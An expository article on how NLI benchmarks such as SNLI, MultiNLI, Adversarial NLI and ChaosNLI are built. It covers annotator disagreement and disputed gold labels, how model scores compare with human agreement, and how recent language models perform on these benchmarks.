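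The theorem leaves room for a fourth round to help, because for an ε of 5% the floor is about 0.03%, far below the 2.75% that three rounds guarantee. It rules out only a guarantee of improvement. The researchers also simulated the process 50 times on SNLI, using only pairs that a first model had labelled correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. Each round gave more weight to the pairs that the latest model got wrong. The majority vote's error levelled off above zero, as it did in 100 simulations on a set of images. These simulations reweighted existing examples, whereas real writers can invent new ones.

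The gains that Wallace and colleagues saw after round 4 are consistent with the theory. The theory assumes that every round has enough data to reach the same error rate ε, but their models were also improving because they had more data each round.

Shirali and colleagues found that a more complicated design reduces the error to the order of ε³. It runs three rounds, treats the majority vote as a single model, collects that model's errors, and repeats the whole procedure twice more. The benchmark therefore needs nine rounds in a fixed order, which few organizers could manage.

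All these results assume that every label is right. If some labels are effectively random, and their share of the data exceeds the classifier's error rate ε, then no model could learn a large share of the later examples. Suppose 50 of 1,000 three-label examples have random labels, and a model gets 2% of the other 950 wrong. It will disagree with about 33 of the random labels and 19 of the others, so examples with random labels make up 5% of the original data but nearly two-thirds of the apparent errors.

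## Disputed labels and the room left in the scores

Because annotators disagree, a model can seem to be better than people at SNLI and MultiNLI, even though people's judgments define the task. During validation, a single annotator's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time on SNLI and 88.7% on MultiNLI. In 2019, Nie and colleagues, who built Adversarial NLI, reported 92.9% and 91.0% for a RoBERTa model.

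The human figures are lower than the models' even though the annotators' own votes help decide the gold label, which raises their agreement with it. They are lower because a model can score well just by giving the most popular answer. If 80% of all possible annotators would label a pair entailment and 20% neutral, and the gold label is the majority of five votes, a model that answers entailment will match the gold label more often than an individual annotator will.

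- Entailment wins the vote 94% of the time, so a model that always answers entailment on such pairs scores 94%.
- The five voters match the result of their own vote 81% of the time on average.
- A sixth person, who had no vote, matches it 77% of the time.

A model can match the gold label more often than a new annotator without reading the pair any better, by predicting the answer most people would give. Hundreds of thousands of training labels are a good guide to that answer. The original five voters' agreement with the gold label overstates how well a new annotator would do, because their own votes helped decide it. The gap is widest on pairs where people are evenly divided between two labels. There, the original voters match the gold label 69% of the time and a new annotator 50%.

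A majority vote among several people is a fairer comparison for a model. Nangia and Bowman's five-person votes scored 92.0% on MultiNLI's matched pairs, about a point above RoBERTa. How much higher a model could score depends on how many gold labels a larger group of people would agree with.

### A hundred labels for each pair

In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 50 crowd workers rate each of nearly 500 pairs from five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, on a scale instead of choosing one of three labels. Opinion on many pairs stayed divided as they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context the raters saw. If each pair had one right label and annotators only made occasional mistakes, the answers would have converged as more people were asked. The models of the time were uncertain too, but their uncertainty did not match the disagreement among people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski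 therefore proposed scoring models on how well they predict the whole spread of human answers.

A larger study, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), kept the usual three labels. Its dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 100 new judgments for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs. Because the researchers wanted to measure disagreement, they couldn't treat it as a sign of carelessness, so they tested workers on pairs where more than 95% of 50 people had chosen the same label. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test of five such pairs. One in ten of the later pairs was a hidden check, and the system blocked anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75%.

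The majority label among the 100 differed from the original gold label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Nie, Zhou and Bansal had picked only development pairs on which three of the five original votes agreed, so these rates don't apply to the datasets as a whole. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MultiNLI development set. These shares are minimums, since nobody relabelled the remaining pairs.

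Careful annotators could produce many of these changes without making a mistake. Suppose a share *p* of people would call a pair neutral and the rest, *q* = 1 − *p*, would call it entailment. Five votes split three to two for neutral with probability 10*p*³*q*², and three to two for entailment with probability 10*p*²*q*³. These probabilities are in the ratio *p* to *q*, so if entailment is the less popular label, it wins a three-to-two vote with probability *q*. If a quarter of people hold the minority view, the less popular label wins a quarter of the three-to-two votes, which is about the rate that ChaosNLI found on SNLI.

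Some changes are too lopsided for that explanation. One premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original votes were three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral. If only 7% of people favor entailment, five votes will split three to two in its favor about three times in a thousand. Differences in the instructions may have mattered. SNLI's workers were thinking about a photo, and somebody who pictures the woman may well assume that music is playing. The condensed instructions printed in the ChaosNLI paper mention only a "context" and a "statement".

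The changed labels put a rough limit on the scores. A model that always gave the answer most people prefer would be marked wrong on pairs where the gold label differs, limiting it to about 96% on SNLI's development set and 95% on MultiNLI's matched one. The best SNLI result on the Stanford group's page, from 2021, is 93.1% on the test set. If the test set is similar, at most about three points remain, and a model could gain some of those, or pass the limit, only by learning the quirks of the original labels.

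### How divided people are, and whether models know it

ChaosNLI measures disagreement with entropy. If a share *pᵢ* of people choose label *i*, then

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

which is 0 bits when everybody agrees, 1 bit for an even split between two labels and 1.58 bits for an even split among three. One MultiNLI premise reads "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." Of the 100 labels, 69 were contradiction, 31 neutral and none entailment. The entropy is

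−(0.31 × log₂ 0.31 + 0.69 × log₂ 0.69) = 0.52 + 0.37 = 0.89 bits

so this pair is nearly as divisive as an even split. Whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise depends on whether the speaker thinks the Cubans' objection makes annexation a bad idea, which the sentence doesn't settle.

The average entropy of ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs is 0.80. In a pilot study, 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed averaged 0.31, so people can still disagree about unanimously labeled pairs, though far less.

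To compare a model with the crowd, Nie, Zhou and Bansal treated the probabilities that the model gives to the three labels as if they were shares of people. With *p* for the human shares, *q* for the model's probabilities and *m* for the average of the two, they calculated

KL(*p* ‖ *m*) = Σ *pᵢ* log (*pᵢ* / *mᵢ*)

JSD = √( ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*) )

The quantity under the root is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its square root is a distance that is 0 when *p* and *q* are the same. The published figures fit natural logarithms, which give a maximum distance of about 0.83. On the Cuba pair, a model that is certain of contradiction and one that gives contradiction 70% and neutral 30% both count as correct under accuracy, but the first is 0.35 away from the crowd's distribution and the second only 0.01.

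The table gives average distances on ChaosNLI. The nine models, fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI, include BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

| Compared with the 100 labels | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Closest of nine models | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Another 100 people (200 pairs per dataset) | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On the MultiNLI pairs, no model matched the crowd's distribution of labels more closely than a program that gives each label a probability of one third. That isn't surprising, because training on a single label per pair rewards confident predictions. The two groups of people gave almost the same spread of answers, so the spread is a stable property of the pair, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found.

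The second group's labels also showed that the gold labels on these pairs are unreliable. Its majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs, but matched the original gold label on only 77.5% and 66%. Models were less accurate on pairs that people disagreed about more, with accuracy falling from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Nie and colleagues concluded that people disagreed about most of the pairs that models still got wrong on SNLI and MultiNLI, and questioned the value of improving scores on those pairs.

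### Mistakes and defensible readings

Not every minority answer is defensible. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports a failed attempt to collect inference labels for one linguistic construction. Workers disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario, and usually only one of their labels was correct. A reader can't tell from a 69 to 31 split whether the 31 had another reading or hadn't thought hard enough.

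Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, tried to separate annotation errors from human label variation, which is disagreement that reflects real differences in interpretation. Four annotators (computational linguistics students and one of the researchers) worked through 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs in two rounds.

1. Each annotator chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label chosen. This produced 1,933 explanations.
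2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The explanations included their own, which they might not have recognized.

A label counts as an error if the annotators who gave it reject all of their own explanations for it. If any of them accepts their own explanation, the label counts as valid, even if the other three annotators disagree.

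According to one premise, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint because marginal costs are low. The hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, because the premise gives a minimum price and no maximum. Another chose contradiction, citing the premise's figure of 5 or 6 cents, and a fourth chose entailment. In the second round, the annotators who had chosen contradiction and entailment rejected their own explanations, so both labels count as errors. But two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction. If the other annotators' judgments decided which labels were valid, contradiction would be a valid reading.

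| | Different labels across the 500 pairs | Labels per pair | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by a writer | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by most of the others | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but can handle annotators who choose several labels. The writers judged 129 of their 878 labels, or 15%, to be errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that 37.6% of pairs contained errors, but 129 labels can't cover that many pairs (188), so the figure probably counts every pair with at least one rejected explanation. Without the errors, the pairs still have one and a half labels on average. Both kinds of disagreement are therefore common in this sample, but it came from pairs already known to be disputed and isn't a guide to MultiNLI as a whole. The test also depends on people admitting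 mistakes, and they may give up a reasonable reading after seeing three colleagues argue for another, or defend a poor one.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reports a statistical model of the VariErr data in which the odds of departing from the consensus label were nine times higher on ambiguous pairs. For a typical annotator, that raises the probability from about 6% to about 35%. Part of the link is automatic, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to decide which pairs were ambiguous. A more informative result is that the odds of annotators rejecting their own explanations were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs. One would expect this if the people who departed from the consensus on those pairs had a real reason to.

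Some disagreements are about the boundary between labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the explanations in VariErr and a similar dataset into eight kinds of reasoning. In some cases, two people gave the same reason, that the premise doesn't mention something, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction. Annotators also differed in how often they chose neutral. Three of VariErr's four annotators chose it more than half the time, and the fourth chose it 44% of the time. A test whose gold labels come from a small group partly measures agreement with that group's habits.

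Difficult logic accounts for little of the disagreement. Readers might lose track of the fact that "No dogs bark" entails "No puppies bark", while "Some dogs bark" doesn't entail "Some puppies bark". In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) used a program to find words such as "not", "few", "most" and "only" in the hypotheses of ChaosNLI's 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. These words explained only a few percent of the variation in label entropy. One of the most divisive examples has none of them. Its premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful", its hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful, and people split 25 to 49 to 26 between entailment, neutral and contradiction. Read strictly, the premise leaves the matter open, but some people infer from "can be" that some offices aren't helpful.

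Outvoted annotators are often confident in their labels. In the relabelling by Riedler and colleagues, annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and the average was 5.4 on unanimous pairs and 4.7 where the vote was three to two. In the same relabelling, entailment became the majority label on 31 of the 225 neutral SNLI pairs when the premises were captions.

Language models might do some of this checking more cheaply. In *VARIERR NLI*, GPT-4 was the best automatic method at finding labels that annotators had given and later rejected. It did much better than methods built for the purpose, but worse than people. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had four open models both write the explanations and judge them. Three of the four wrote explanations for all three labels on every pair, while people had explained 1.76 labels on average. When a model judged its own explanations one at a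 time, it mostly approved of them. It gave lower scores when it saw the competing explanations together, which is how VariErr's annotators had seen them.

Zuo and colleagues also trained models on the labels left after removing errors. The models better predicted how people's answers were spread when language models, rather than human annotators, had identified the errors to remove. The test compared predictions with ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item, which include careless answers, so a method can match them more closely without being better at recognizing mistakes.

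### Large language models on the three datasets

After 2020, developers of large language models mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) note that GPT-3's was the only major release paper to include one, a low score on part of Adversarial NLI. To find out whether the old benchmarks were still useful, they tested six models released in 2023 and 2024: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three from Mistral. All were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples, then a new pair with lettered answers, and took the letter it gave the highest probability as its answer.

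Without examples, the language models did poorly on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and Adversarial NLI. One example improved their scores a great deal, and the gains levelled off after three or four. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some benchmarks, and MultiNLI was among the datasets with the highest scores. This was no better than the 91.0% that fine-tuned RoBERTa scored on MultiNLI in 2019, but RoBERTa had trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, while the language models were given about ten at most. On round 3 of Adversarial NLI, the larger models scored far higher than a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%.

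Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and Adversarial NLI, so Madaan and colleagues consider these benchmarks still useful for comparing models. They also trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and tested them during training. The larger one began to improve on Adversarial NLI after training on about 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and passed the fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. The smaller one was still at chance on SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS when training stopped at two trillion tokens.

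The scores could be inflated if the test examples appeared in the models' training text. To check, the researchers measured the share of each test example's tokens that fell within eight-token sequences also found in the training text of their own two models. They then compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the examples whose share was below a given threshold. On SNLI and MultiNLI, many examples shared text with the training data, but removing them barely changed accuracy. The overlap probably comes from the premises, which are public captions, books and reports, and finding a premise in the training data doesn't reveal the label. Almost every Adversarial NLI example had some overlap, so too few clean examples remained for a reliable comparison at the strictest threshold.

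This is reasonable evidence that contamination isn't behind the high scores, but it has limits. The researchers checked the two models they had trained, but not the public models whose scores they report. One of the two scored at chance on SNLI and MultiNLI, so it had no high score there for contamination to explain. A search for matching sequences also misses reworded examples in the training data.

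Madaan and colleagues then read 40 of the MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, had got "wrong", and found some room for interpretation in every one. On the Cuba pair, the model answered neutral, as did 31 of the 100 people in ChaosNLI. In another pair, the premise is that somebody thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". The gold label is neutral, but the model chose entailment, as did 66 of the 100 people.

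Some of the model's correct answers were just as doubtful. It agreed with the gold label that "Sorry but that's how it is" contradicts a sentence saying there are no apologies about it, but 48 people chose entailment and 40 chose contradiction.

The printed examples all come from ChaosNLI, which consists of disputed pairs. If the 40 errors did too, the researchers were almost certain to find them debatable, and the result doesn't show that most of the model's errors across MultiNLI are debatable. A fairer test is whether the model agrees with the crowd more often than with the gold label. The table shows accuracy on ChaosNLI's pairs measured against each. The figures for RoBERTa and the second group of people are from Nie, Zhou and Bansal.

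| | SNLI, gold label | SNLI, majority of 100 | MultiNLI, gold label | MultiNLI, majority of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large), fine-tuned, 2020 | 74.9% | 78.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 | 60.4% | 58.5% | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 64.6% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Another 100 people (200 pairs) | 77.5% | 94.0% | 66.0% | 86.0% |

On the MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa matched the gold labels about as often as a majority of 100 people did, but it matched the crowd's preferred labels more than 20 points less often. It was trained on MultiNLI, so it had probably learned some conventions of the original annotators that a new crowd doesn't share. The two Llama models were shown only a handful of examples, and they agreed with the crowd more than with the gold labels, by 10 points for the 70B model and nearly 6 for the 405B. The gold labels therefore explain part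 of the Llama models' deficit on MultiNLI. But the largest model's 69.7% is still well below 86%, so it was also missing answers on which two separate crowds agreed.

Madaan and colleagues found that larger models matched the spread of human answers more closely than smaller ones, and that models moved closer to it during training. The models tested in the 2020 ChaosNLI study had shown no such effect of size. All of Madaan and colleagues' models were closer to the human answers than a guess giving each label equal probability, but much further from them than a second group of people. The size of this last difference is uncertain, because Madaan and colleagues call their measure a divergence but take the human figure from Nie, Zhou and Bansal, who used the square root of the divergence.

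Scores on SNLI from 2026 are similar to those of earlier years. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* reports 91.6% for a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 with only 0.8 billion parameters. Riedler and colleagues prompted 13 models that take both text and images on their relabelled SNLI pairs, using the captions as premises and giving no solved examples. InternVL3.5, with 4 billion parameters, matched the new majority label on 91.4% of pairs, while Molmo 2, with 8 billion, matched it on 61.8%. Most of those pairs are neutral, which favors models that tend to answer "neutral".

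### The room left on Adversarial NLI

The labels of Adversarial NLI are also disputed, but its scores have much more room to rise. In round 3, the kappa value implies that one of the first two checkers disagreed on about 32% of the development and test examples, so each matched the final label about 84% of the time. In round 1 the figure was about 86%. These figures also overstate how well people do, because the team kept an example only if enough checkers confirmed its label. A new checker would probably do a little worse. As on SNLI, though, a model that learned the most popular answers could score higher than any one person.

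In the table, the 2019 and 2026 scores are on the test sets, and the 2024 score is on round 3's development set.

| Year | Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa (large), fine-tuned on four NLI datasets | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| 2024 | Best of six base language models, few-shot | – | – | under 70% |
| 2026 | RoBERTa (large), retrained for the graph study | 58.0% | 35.9% | 35.7% |
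| 2026 | Qwen3.5 0.8B, fine-tuned on text | 70.4% | 57.2% | 55.3% |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5 0.8B, fine-tuned on graphs | 57.6% | 48.0% | 44.9% |

None of these results measures the strongest systems of late 2026. The 2024 models were not trained to follow instructions, and they answered with a single letter without working through the problem first. The Qwen model is tiny by current standards and scored at chance on all three rounds before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it still beat the 2019 RoBERTa by 8 points on round 2 and 11 on round 3. Some of that lead may come from the fact that annotators wrote the examples in both rounds to fool RoBERTa models.

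The two RoBERTa rows show how much scores depend on training. The model scored 9 to 16 points lower in the 2026 study than in the original paper, which trained it on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and Adversarial NLI together. The graph study reports single runs for its text models and for all its Adversarial NLI results, so differences of a few points between its rows may be due to chance.

The last row is for the graph system, whose classifier works without the original text. Its developers describe it as competitive with strong text models on rounds 2 and 3 because it matched the published RoBERTa scores. But in 2019 a hypothesis-only RoBERTa, trained on the same four datasets without the premises, scored 46.3% and 42.8% on those rounds. The graph system scores only about two points higher, so matching RoBERTa is little evidence that it can relate one text to another. The text version's lead of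 11 to 12 points over the hypothesis-only model is stronger evidence that a model can now learn to use the premise.
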